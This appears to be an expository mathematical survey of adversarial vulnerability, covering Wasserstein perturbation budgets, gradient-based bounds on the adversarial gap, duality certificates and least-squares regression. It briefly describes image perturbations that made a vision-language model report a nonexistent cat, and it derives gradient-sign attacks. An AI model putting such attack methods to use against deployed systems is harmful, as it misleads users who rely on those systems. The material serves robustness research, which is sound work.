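# When a Trained Model's Adversarial Vulnerability Is Guaranteed: Finite Samples, Wasserstein Perturbations and Loss Gradients

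## What it means for a trained model's vulnerability to be forced

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the model fail. Most work on these perturbations concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and output a label such as "dog". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that a wide variety of models misclassify inputs altered by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Current systems are still vulnerable to them. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps, changing each pixel by at most 4/255, or 1.6%, of the intensity range. When asked about the altered picture, Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (a system that answers questions about images in text), described a tabby cat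 lying on the steps. Over 469 pairs of images, perturbations of this size made the model name the target object, confirm its presence and deny that the original object was there in 38.2% of cases.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add perturbed inputs to the training data. It has reduced models' vulnerability but has not eliminated it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 98 models hardened in this way for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under the worst perturbation a standard suite of attacks can find, is 75.28% when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. These results do not prove that a perfect defence is impossible. Such a proof needs exact definitions of training, the adversary's powers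 and failure.

### Training and the reach of the adversary

A developer has $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its label, and a model with adjustable weights $\theta$. A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. A common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

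$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The same average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution $P_N$, which puts weight $1/N$ on each example. Writing it this way lets us model an adversary that changes the whole distribution instead of one picture at a time. The examples come from a population distribution $P$, which we don't observe directly.

To limit such an adversary one needs a distance between distributions. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the standard choice with two piles of dirt. A transport plan $\pi$ turns one pile into the other by fixing how much mass moves from each place to each other place. For $P_N$ the plan starts from $N$ heaps of mass $1/N$, and it may send a heap to one destination or split it among several. Let $d$ be the cost of moving a unit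 of mass: $\|x-x'\|$ if the label stays the same, and infinity if the label changes. The infinite cost, which Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, also use, means that an adversary with a finite budget can alter inputs and never labels. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ comes from the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\, d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

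The Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ around $P$ contains every distribution $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\delta$, and $\delta$ is the perturbation budget. The worst-case loss is the largest expected loss anywhere in the ball:

$$V_\delta(\theta; P) = \sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_Q\, \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

As $p$ goes to infinity, the average distance in the definition is replaced by the largest distance, so no mass may travel further than $\delta$. This is the pointwise adversary, which may move each input by at most $\delta$, and it covers the pixel-by-pixel limits in the image experiments above. An adversary of finite order has more freedom, since only the mean of the $p$-th powers of the distances must stay within $\delta^p$.

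Two examples show the difference. The inputs are single numbers, and the model computes the score $s(x)=3x$ for positive $x$ and $s(x)=x$ for negative $x$. It predicts class $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ when it is negative, and a score of zero counts as an error. The sample consists of $x=3$ with label $+1$ and $x=-1.3$ with label $-1$, so the model classifies both correctly. The loss is $-y\,s(x)$, which equals $-9$ at $x=3$ and $-1.3$ at $x=-1.3$. Lower loss is better, and negative values cause no problem here.

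With a budget of 1, the pointwise adversary moves both inputs one unit towards zero. The losses rise by 3 and 1, so the average rises by 2. The order-2 adversary must keep the mean squared move at or below 1. It could still move both inputs by one unit, but a unit of movement raises the loss three times as much at $x=3$ as at $x=-1.3$, so the best plan moves $x=3$ by 1.34 units and $x=-1.3$ by 0.45. This raises the average loss by $\sqrt5$, about 2.24. In general, the order-2 ball contains the pointwise ball of the same radius $\delta$, so the order-2 adversary is at least as strong. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the order $p$ as a measure of flexibility from image to image, while the norm inside $d$ governs flexibility from pixel to pixel.

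### The adversarial gap and what forces it

Define the adversarial gap as the worst-case loss minus the loss on unperturbed data:

$$G_\delta(\theta; P) = V_\delta(\theta; P) - \mathbb{E}_P\,\ell(\theta; x, y).$$

Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* that the gap cannot be negative, because the adversary may always leave the data unchanged. A positive gap is unsurprising, since nearly every useful model has one. For small budgets, its size follows from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The values 2 and 2.24 above describe one model, and another model might do better.

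Vulnerability is forced when a positive lower bound on the gap, or on the error rate under attack, holds for every model that meets stated conditions. A positive lower bound on the gap cannot hold for all models, because a model that outputs the same scores for every input has a gap of zero at any budget. The conditions for such a bound must therefore exclude constant models, for instance by requiring that the model fit its data or that its weights solve a training problem.

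*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves a result of the latter kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The theorem assumes that the weights satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations that hold at a constrained optimum, for a training problem that requires a margin of at least 1 on every example. It also assumes that the $m$ examples with a margin of exactly 1 have length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, are few enough and close enough to perpendicular to one another, and include a share of at least $c$ from each class. Then one fixed vector, subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones, reverses the network's output on all $m$ of them. The vector's length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2 m)}$, so relative to the inputs it shrinks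 like $1/(c\sqrt m)$. The theorem also applies to other KKT points, so retraining from a different starting point does not help if the new run ends at one of them.

### The training sample, fresh data and every possible classifier

The claim that a model must be vulnerable can be about three different things. One is the training sample, with the Wasserstein ball centred on $P_N$. The claim then depends only on $N$ known points. The optimal weights satisfy the stationarity conditions of training, which are equations about those same points, so a gap is easiest to prove on the training sample.

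To study vulnerability on fresh data, the ball must be centred on the data distribution $P$ instead of the training sample, and a result for the sample may not hold for $P$. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found that their networks' input gradients differed markedly in size between training and test images. Learning a robust classifier can also take more examples than learning an accurate one. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes a setting in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that withstands constant-size changes to every coordinate takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples.

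If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then its averages under the sample $P_N$ and the population $P$ differ by at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance $W_1(P_N,P)$. But Kuhn and colleagues recall that in $m$ dimensions this distance generally shrinks no faster than $N^{-1/m}$, so halving it takes about $2^m$ times as many examples. For CIFAR-10 images, $m$ is 3,072. Useful results therefore have to work with the average loss of a restricted class of models, as Sinha and colleagues do when they use a training sample to bound the worst-case loss on the population.

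The broadest claim concerns every possible classifier, trained or not. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show how a limit on all classifiers can arise. Suppose that two inputs of different classes lie less than $2\delta$ apart. A pointwise adversary can move either of them to the midpoint, and any label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of the two. Zero error under attack therefore requires the classes to lie at least $2\delta$ apart, even for a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. The argument assumes, by convention, that a moved input keeps its old label. Some other definitions count a mistake only when the prediction disagrees with the true class at the new location, and a perfect classifier has no adversarial error under those definitions.

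An order-2 adversary can use the same midpoint even when the classes are far apart. Let two equally weighted examples with different labels lie at distance $R$. Any classifier is wrong about one of them if that example is moved to the midpoint. The adversary can move a mass of $4\delta^2/R^2$ there, up to the example's full mass of one half, so every classifier has at least that much error under attack. For the two points above, with $R=4.3$ and a budget of $\delta=1$, this is about 22%. The pointwise adversary with the same budget cannot force any error, since a boundary halfway between the points is more than 1 away from both.

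A limit on all classifiers for the population $P$ applies to the trained model on fresh data, but it may not apply on the training sample. If all training inputs lie more than $2\delta$ apart, some classifier is constant on a ball of radius $\delta$ around each of them, and the pointwise adversary fails against it on every training input, even if it does badly elsewhere.

### A higher loss and a changed label

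In the two-point example, neither plan for raising the loss changed a prediction. The pointwise adversary moved the inputs to 2 and $-0.3$, and the order-2 adversary moved them to about 1.66 and $-0.85$, all on the correct side of zero. An order-2 adversary who wants errors would instead move all the mass at $x=-1.3$ to zero, which uses 0.845 of the permitted mean square of 1. The remainder is enough to split the mass at $x=3$ and move 1.7% of the total mass from there to zero. The error rate rises from zero to 51.7%, although the average loss rises by only about 0.8, compared with 2.24 under the order-2 plan that changed no predictions.

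Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call the probability that a perturbation can change the predicted class "adversarial vulnerability", and the average increase in loss "adversarial damage". The two can differ even when the loss only counts errors, because switching from one wrong class to another changes the prediction without increasing the loss.

Because of this mismatch, worst-case loss can favor one model while worst-case error favors another. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two criteria always rank models the same way only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not have this form. With two classes, for example, a model that is barely right on every input the pointwise adversary can reach has a loss just under 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) everywhere and perfect robust accuracy.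 A second model that is barely wrong around 99% of the examples and confidently right around the remaining 1% has a lower worst-case loss, near 0.686, but a robust accuracy of only 1%. Le and colleagues show that such reversals are possible at every positive budget and every order, and they also found pairs of trained networks that the two criteria rank in opposite ways. A lower bound on the gap therefore does not by itself guarantee that any input is misclassified.

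### Two meanings of concentration

Proofs about vulnerability rely on "concentration" in two unrelated senses. One is sampling concentration, which means that an average over $N$ examples is close to its population value. For a model fixed in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the two differ by more than $t$ by $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. With 10,000 examples, the chance of a difference above 0.02 is less than 0.07%, whatever the dimension of the inputs. A trained model is not fixed in advance, because its weights depend on the sample, so a proof about it has to bound the difference for many candidate models at once.

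Concentration of measure is a property of the population and does not depend on sample size. In some high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. For example, a typical point from the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions lies about 55 from the origin, but at least 99% of the probability lies within 4.7 of any region that holds 1% of it. If a classifier errs on such a region, an adversary who can move inputs by 4.7 can push almost every input into it, and more training data would help only if it shrank the region.

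Sampling concentration thus extends a conclusion about the training sample to fresh data, while concentration of measure supports limits on all classifiers with a given ordinary error. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) treats concentration of measure and insufficient data as separate explanations of adversarial examples. One argument can also use both kinds of concentration. For example, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses independent samples to estimate how strongly a distribution's measure concentrates, and defines intrinsic robustness as the best adversarial robustness that any classifier in a given family can reach.

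### What a theorem has to specify

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) concludes that its title question is "ill-posed", because the limits on robustness depend on the data, the adversary's strength and how perturbations are measured. Every theorem on forced vulnerability must specify all three, as well as the class of models it covers.

A perturbation budget means little unless its norm is specified. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by 8/255, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, whereas the Euclidean part of the benchmark that Bunzel used allows only 0.5. In $d$ dimensions, a fixed change per coordinate corresponds to a Euclidean length that grows like $\sqrt d$. A theorem that guarantees adversarial examples at a constant Euclidean distance therefore describes smaller changes per pixel as images get larger.

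The assumptions about data are harder to check. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable, even for perfect classifiers, when the classes have bounded densities over a high-dimensional cube, and proofs that they are avoidable when each class is sufficiently localised. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to the bounded-density assumption, arguing that image data do not fill the cube and become more sharply peaked as resolution grows. This is a good reason not to apply the cube theorems to photographs, but it does not show that classes of photographs are localised enough for adversarial examples to be avoidable.

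Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a shallow linear model cannot stay constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs. A network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate a function that does both, but training may not produce such a network.

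## Loss gradients and the first effect of a small perturbation

Hold a model's weights $\theta$ fixed and let the budget $\delta$ shrink towards zero. Over such short distances a differentiable loss is nearly linear in the input, and its slope is the input gradient $\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)$. The adversarial gap is then proportional to the budget:

$$G_\delta(\theta;P) = \delta\, S_q + o(\delta), \qquad S_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_P \,\|\nabla_x \ell(\theta;x,y)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

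The remainder $o(\delta)$ becomes negligible next to $\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks. The exponent $q$ depends on the adversary's order $p$. For the pointwise adversary, $p=\infty$ and $q=1$, so $S_q$ is the plain average of the gradient norms. For the order-2 adversary, $q=2$ and $S_q$ is their root mean square.

The star marks the dual norm, $\|g\|_*=\sup\{\langle g,v\rangle : \|v\|\le 1\}$, which for the loss gradient $g$ is the fastest rise in the loss per unit of distance. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the adversary may change every pixel value by up to the same amount, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. Suppose the partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image all have size 0.01. A perturbation of 8/255 per value, with every sign chosen to raise the loss, increases it by about 0.96 to first order. With random signs,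 most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is about 0.017.

In the two-point example above, the gradient norms are 3 at $x=3$ and 1 at $x=-1.3$. The formula reproduces the gaps found earlier at a budget of 1: $(1+3)/2=2$ for the pointwise adversary and $\sqrt{(1+9)/2}\approx 2.24$ for order 2. Lower orders let the adversary spend more of the budget where the gradient is large:

| Order $p$ | Exponent $q$ | Move where the gradient norm is 1 | Move where it is 3 | Gap |
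|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 1 | $1.00\,\delta$ | $1.00\,\delta$ | $2.00\,\delta$ |
| 4 | 4/3 | $0.78\,\delta$ | $1.13\,\delta$ | $2.08\,\delta$ |
| 2 | 2 | $0.45\,\delta$ | $1.34\,\delta$ | $2.24\,\delta$ |
| 3/2 | 3 | $0.17\,\delta$ | $1.55\,\delta$ | $2.41\,\delta$ |

As $p$ falls towards 1, the gap approaches $3\delta$, which is the budget times the largest gradient norm. Because this loss is linear on either side of zero, the formula is exact here until the adversary can raise the loss more by pushing an input across zero. That happens at a budget of 1.3 for the pointwise adversary and about 1.45 for order 2.

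### Proof of the formula

The proof follows Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*. Suppose the adversary moves an input from $x$ to $x+z$, where $z$ is random if the plan splits the mass at $x$. Adding up the slope of the loss along the line between the two points gives

$$\ell(x+z)-\ell(x)=\int_0^1\langle\nabla_x\ell(x+tz),z\rangle\,dt\ \le\ \int_0^1\|\nabla_x\ell(x+tz)\|_*\,\|z\|\,dt.$$

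Now average over the data. Hölder's inequality bounds the mean of a product $AB$ of non-negative quantities by $(\mathbb{E}A^q)^{1/q}(\mathbb{E}B^p)^{1/p}$. With $B=\|z\|$, the second factor is at most $\delta$, because that is the budget. Hence the gap is at most

$$\delta\,\sup_z\int_0^1\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x+tz)\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q}\,dt,$$

where the supremum runs over all displacements within the budget. As $\delta$ shrinks, the points $x+tz$ close in on the original inputs and the integral tends to $S_q$. This proves the upper bound.

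For the lower bound it is enough to exhibit one perturbation that achieves $\delta S_q$. Write $g$ for the gradient at $x$ and let $h$ be a direction of length 1 in which the loss rises fastest, so that $\langle g,h\rangle=\|g\|_*$. Move each input by

$$z=\delta\left(\frac{\|g\|_*}{S_q}\right)^{q-1}h.$$

Since $p(q-1)=q$, the mean of $\|z\|^p$ is $\delta^p\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|_*^q/S_q^q=\delta^p$, so this plan uses the whole budget. To first order, it raises the average loss by $\mathbb{E}\langle g,z\rangle=\delta\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|_*^q/S_q^{q-1}=\delta S_q$, which matches the upper bound. If $S_q$ is zero, the construction is undefined but unnecessary, because the gap is never negative.

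The construction can also be used to attack the model. For order 2, each input moves a distance proportional to its gradient norm, as in the table. For the pointwise adversary, the exponent $q-1$ is zero, so every input with a nonzero gradient moves the full distance $\delta$. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, $h$ consists of the signs of the partial derivatives, and the attack becomes the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, as Bai and colleagues point out.

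### Conditions, and what goes wrong at order 1

Bartl and colleagues prove the formula for orders strictly between 1 and infinity. They assume that the gradient is continuous and grows no faster than a constant times $1+|x|^{p-1}$, that the inputs have a finite $p$-th moment, and that the boundary of the set of permitted inputs has probability zero. The dual norm must also be strictly convex, which rules out pixel-by-pixel limits. Bai and colleagues extend the result to such limits and to the pointwise adversary, for losses with a finite Lipschitz constant. Their version holds for any distribution, including the empirical one.

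Images can easily violate the boundary condition. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, any image with a fully black or fully saturated pixel lies on the boundary. The adversary may be unable to follow the gradient there, so the formula can overstate the gap.

ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps. When the data distribution has a density and distances are Euclidean, Bartl and colleagues need the gradient to be continuous only outside a set of volume zero, so a network with kinks can still satisfy the condition. A training sample has no density, but the proof still works for it if no example lies exactly on a kink.

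Order 1 is excluded for a more basic reason, which is that a few distant moves can change the average loss as much as many short ones. Moving a mass $m$ over a distance $R$ uses $mR^p$ of a total allowance of $\delta^p$, so the adversary can move at most a mass of $\delta^p/R^p$ that far. For $p>1$ this mass shrinks faster than $\delta$, and its effect on the average loss is part of the remainder, but for $p=1$ it shrinks only in proportion to $\delta$.

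Bartl and colleagues give an example where the formula fails at order 1. The loss is $x^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, and all the data sit at zero, where the gradient vanishes. An order-1 adversary can raise the average loss by $\delta$ by moving a mass of $\delta$ from 0 to 1, but the formula gives a first-order increase of zero. On a finite sample, the correct slope at order 1 is the largest ratio of loss increase to distance moved, over all examples and all the points each could move to. The largest gradient norm is only a lower bound on that ratio.

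The theorem of Bartl and colleagues also covers a developer who anticipates the attack and chooses the weights to minimise the worst-case loss. For small budgets, this minimum rises at the rate $S_q$, evaluated at the ordinary optimum where $S_q$ is smallest. To first order, robust training therefore does no better than choosing that optimum, and it cannot remove the linear term if every ordinary optimum has nonzero input gradients. The result requires that optimal weights exist and that the robust ones approach ordinary ones as the budget vanishes. With cross-entropy, optimal weights may not exist when a model separates the training classes perfectly, because larger weights may always reduce the loss further.

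### When every input gradient is zero

If the gradient vanishes at every input, $S_q=0$ and the gap shrinks faster than $\delta$ as $\delta$ goes to zero. This happens under squared loss when a model fits every training example exactly. The loss at each example is then zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient at each training input is also zero.

The next term in the expansion is the curvature of the loss, that is, its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Bartl and colleagues give an upper bound with such a term for orders above 2. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, turns the bound into an exact expansion for data distributions in which no single point has positive probability. In one dimension, and for small $\delta$, the gap equals the largest value of

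$$\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\ell'(x)\,T(x)]+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell''(x)\,T(x)^2]$$

up to a remainder smaller than $\delta^2$, where $T$ ranges over all displacements with $\mathbb{E}|T|^p\le 1$. When the gradients are zero only the curvature part remains. Maximising it by Hölder's inequality gives, for $p>2$ and Euclidean distances,

$$G_\delta=\frac{\delta^2}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\lambda_+^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}+o(\delta^2),\qquad r=\frac{p}{p-2}.$$

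Here $\lambda_+$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction at $x$, or zero if the loss does not curve upwards in any direction. The same formula holds for a finite training sample, because Bartl and colleagues' upper bound covers it and the adversary can attain the bound by moving each example along its direction of greatest curvature. For two examples with zero gradients and curvatures of 1 and 3, the gap is $\delta^2$ for the pointwise adversary ($r=1$) and about $1.12\,\delta^2$ for order 4 ($r=2$). For squared loss, $\lambda_+$ at an exactly fitted example is twice the squared gradient norm of the model's output, so a steep model is still vulnerable, but only at second order.

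At order 2 and below, this picture can fail because of distant moves, as it did at order 1. With the loss $x^2$ again and all data at zero, pointwise and order-2 adversaries both achieve a gap of $\delta^2$, but an order-1.5 adversary does better by moving a mass of $\delta^{1.5}$ to 1, for a gap of $\delta^{1.5}$. If the loss is $x^4$ instead, the curvature at zero vanishes as well as the gradient. The pointwise gap falls to $\delta^4$, while the order-2 adversary still achieves $\delta^2$ by moving a mass of $\delta^2$ to 1.

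Sauldubois also gives an explicit second-order formula. It adds to the linear approximation half the average curvature along the displacement that is optimal to first order, times $\delta^2$. The formula requires gradients bounded away from zero and a loss that curves downwards at the data, conditions that many trained models will not meet. In a numerical example, the linear approximation differed significantly from the true worst case once the budget exceeded 0.25, while second-order approximations remained close.

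### Upper bounds that hold at a finite budget

Expansions describe what happens as the budget vanishes. To guarantee something at a budget of, say, $\delta=1$, one needs an upper bound without a remainder, and duality provides it. Choose a price $\gamma\ge0$ per unit of transport cost, and let the adversary move each input wherever the loss minus the price of the move is largest:

$$\varphi_\gamma(x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\,\|x'-x\|^p\big\}.$$

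For $1\le p<\infty$, the worst-case loss is then

$$V_\delta(\theta;P)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\,\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_P\,\varphi_\gamma(x,y)\big\}.$$

Under any permitted plan, the average of the loss minus the transport penalty is at most $\mathbb{E}_P\varphi_\gamma$, and the average penalty is at most $\gamma\delta^p$. Adding these bounds proves one half of the equation, that every choice of $\gamma$ gives an upper bound on the average loss. Blanchet and Murthy proved the other half, that the best $\gamma$ makes the bound exact, and Sinha and colleagues give an alternative proof for convex, continuous cost functions.

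In the two-point example with order 2 and $\delta=1$, the best multiplier is $\gamma\approx1.118$. Then $\varphi_\gamma$ exceeds the original loss by 2.01 at $x=3$ and by 0.22 at $x=-1.3$, an average of 1.118. Adding $\gamma\delta^2=1.118$ gives 2.24, the exact gap. Setting $\gamma=2$ instead gives 2.63, a valid but loose bound.

The hard part in practice is the supremum inside $\varphi_\gamma$. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding worst-case perturbations is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units. They avoid the problem by using smooth units, for which the gradient has a Lipschitz constant $L$. If the price is high enough relative to $L$, the cost of moving bends downwards more strongly than the loss can bend upwards, and ordinary gradient ascent finds the maximum. The same smoothness assumption gives a simple guarantee for order 2 with Euclidean distance. A second-order Taylor bound on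 each move, followed by Hölder's inequality, yields

$$G_\delta\le\delta\,S_2+\frac{L}{2}\,\delta^2$$

at every budget. Small gradients certify robustness only together with a limit on how fast they can grow.

Sinha and colleagues go further and certify the population loss from $N$ training examples. If the loss is bounded, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, simultaneously for all weights, budgets and prices,

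$$V_\delta(\theta;P)\le\gamma\,\delta^2+\mathbb{E}_{P_N}\varphi_\gamma+\varepsilon_N(t).$$

The term $\varepsilon_N(t)$ comes from sampling concentration and measures how rich the class of models is. For a model with $D$ weights, it is of order $\sqrt{D/N}$. The certificate is tightest at the budget the adversary uses on the training sample under penalty $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is large enough, that budget is zero only if the loss gradient is zero at every training point, since otherwise a small perturbation raises the loss by more than the penalty it incurs.

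For a model with a million weights trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, $\sqrt{D/N}$ is about 4 before any constants, so the guarantee is useless for a loss of ordinary size. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical use. Their alternative applies duality directly to a set of test examples, which needs no sampling term but certifies only the average over those examples.

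The experiments tested the certificate on MNIST and on an artificial task in the plane, in which a small network had to tell points near the origin from points further out. On the artificial task, the certificate nearly equalled the worst-case loss measured on test data around the budget reached in training, and on MNIST it also stayed above the measured loss. The plotted certificates leave out $\varepsilon_N(t)$, however, so the experiments show that the training-sample part tracks the test loss but do not test the full guarantee. On MNIST, the inner problem met the concavity condition for only 98% of the training images.

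### Small gradients at a finite budget

A model can have almost no loss gradient at its training examples and still fail a short distance away. This is common with cross-entropy loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the total probability a network assigns to wrong classes appears to control the size of its loss gradient, so confident correct predictions have small gradients.

In a two-class model with loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the margin $m$ is the correct class's lead in score. If $m$ is 10 at a single example and falls by 10 for each unit moved in the worst direction, the gradient norm there is $10/(1+e^{10})$, about 0.00045. For a budget of 1, the formula therefore predicts a gap of 0.00045, but the pointwise adversary in fact reaches the decision boundary, where the loss is 0.693.

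Doubling every score lowers the gradient norm to 0.00000004 but changes no decision. A developer who monitored only training gradients would see the norm fall ten-thousandfold, even though the model is exactly as easy to fool as before because the boundary is still one unit away.

Under a finite-order adversary the formula can fail at much smaller budgets. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, points out that the first-order estimate is not a true upper bound and gives bounds that hold at every budget. They use the growth function $\Delta_i(t)$, the largest rise in the loss on example $i$ within distance $t$. An adversary of order $p$ can move a fraction $(\delta/t)^p$ of each example's mass over any distance $t\ge\delta$, so

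$$G_\delta\ \ge\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \sup_{t\ge\delta}\Big(\frac{\delta}{t}\Big)^p\Delta_i(t).$$

For the upper bound, Chu takes the largest growth function over all examples, views it as a function of $t^p$, and replaces it with the smallest concave function above it. Neither bound needs a differentiable loss.

In the example with margin 10, a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the distance to the boundary. The first-order formula predicts a gap of 0.000045, and the pointwise gap is 0.00008. The best order-2 attack moves 0.25% of the mass two units, well past the boundary, where the loss is 10. The resulting gap is 0.025, more than 500 times the prediction. Chu's upper and lower bounds both equal this value to within rounding. For this model, the formula is accurate at order 2 only for budgets up to about 0.0001. Doubling the scores almost eliminates the gradient but raises the order-2 gap at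 a budget of 0.1 to 0.05.

Some defences hide gradients instead of making the model robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recall that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) defeated the leading defences of this type by reconstructing approximate gradients.

### Tests on trained networks

Experiments are needed to determine whether first-order effects explain much of the vulnerability of real networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained identically designed networks with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. They varied the regularisation by penalising the input gradient, adding perturbed images to the training set, or training against an attack that takes several gradient steps. They then attacked each network with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, too small to see.

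The average gradient norm nearly determined the share of images whose predicted class the attack could change, regardless of how the network was trained. A separate comparison tested ten networks, trained with gradient penalties of different strengths, against several single-step and iterative attacks. The level of vulnerability differed between attacks, but under each attack it rose almost linearly with the gradient norm. To first order, training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images is the same as penalizing the gradient norm, and the two methods gave almost the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy.

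These results show that gradient norms rank networks well, but testing whether the formula also predicts the size of the gap requires comparing the measured rise in loss with $\delta S_1$. The researchers did this on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, using a smaller attack of 0.08% of the pixel range. The gradient norm tracked the rise in loss throughout training, but the gradients at the images were on average only half as large as those between the images and their perturbed versions. The actual gap was therefore about twice the first-order prediction, even for so small an attack. With an error this large, the gradient is still useful for comparing models but cannot serve as a certificate.

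Enlarging the images also let the researchers vary the input dimension without changing the content. They used widths of 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels and networks with the same number of parameters. On test images, the average sum of absolute partial derivatives grew in proportion to the square root of the input dimension, as theory predicts for networks with random initial weights. Vulnerability also grew, while accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger training against attacks weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

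After roughly 50 epochs (passes through the training data), gradient norms kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. Test cross-entropy also rose, although the share of misclassified test images kept falling. For these networks, $S_1$ computed on the training sample would have understated the first-order gap on fresh data, and by more the longer training continued.

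## Least squares and weight decay: what optimal weights leave behind

On the training sample, the first-order gap disappears only if the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero at every example. Training instead sets the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights to zero. Linear regression shows exactly how these two conditions differ. The model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as $\theta\cdot x$, and the loss is the squared error $(y-\theta\cdot x)^2$.

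Write $r_i=y_i-\theta\cdot x_i$ for the residual, the error left over at example $i$. Least-squares weights satisfy the normal equations

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i\,x_i=0,$$

while the input gradient at example $i$ is $-2r_i\theta$. This gradient is zero only if the model fits the example exactly or all the weights are zero. The normal equations require much less: the residuals, multiplied by the inputs, must cancel on average.

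Fitting a line through the origin to three examples with inputs $x=1,2,3$ and targets $y=1,2,2$ gives a least-squares weight of $11/14\approx0.786$ and residuals of $3/14$, $6/14$ and $-5/14$. The residuals multiplied by their inputs are $3/14$, $12/14$ and $-15/14$, which add up to zero. The input gradients are $-0.34$, $-0.67$ and $0.56$. None of them is zero, and their average size is 0.52.

### The exact worst-case loss

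For the order-2 adversary, the worst-case squared loss has a closed form at every budget:

$$V_\delta(\theta;P)=\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\,r^2}+\delta\,\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality. If a transport plan $\pi$ moves $x$ to $x'$, the residual changes by $-\theta\cdot(x'-x)$, so

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi(y-\theta\cdot x')^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\,r^2}+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi(\theta\cdot(x'-x))^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\,r^2}+\delta\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

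The adversary reaches this bound by moving each input a distance proportional to the size of its residual, in the direction that enlarges the residual fastest. Every residual then grows by the same factor. If all residuals are zero, moving every input by $\delta$ also reaches the bound.

Mehrabi and colleagues used duality to derive the formula for Euclidean distances. In their proof, the penalty $\gamma$ per unit of squared distance must be at least $\|\theta\|^2$, because below that the squared loss grows faster than the penalty and the difference between them has no upper limit. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) proves the formula for any norm on the inputs.

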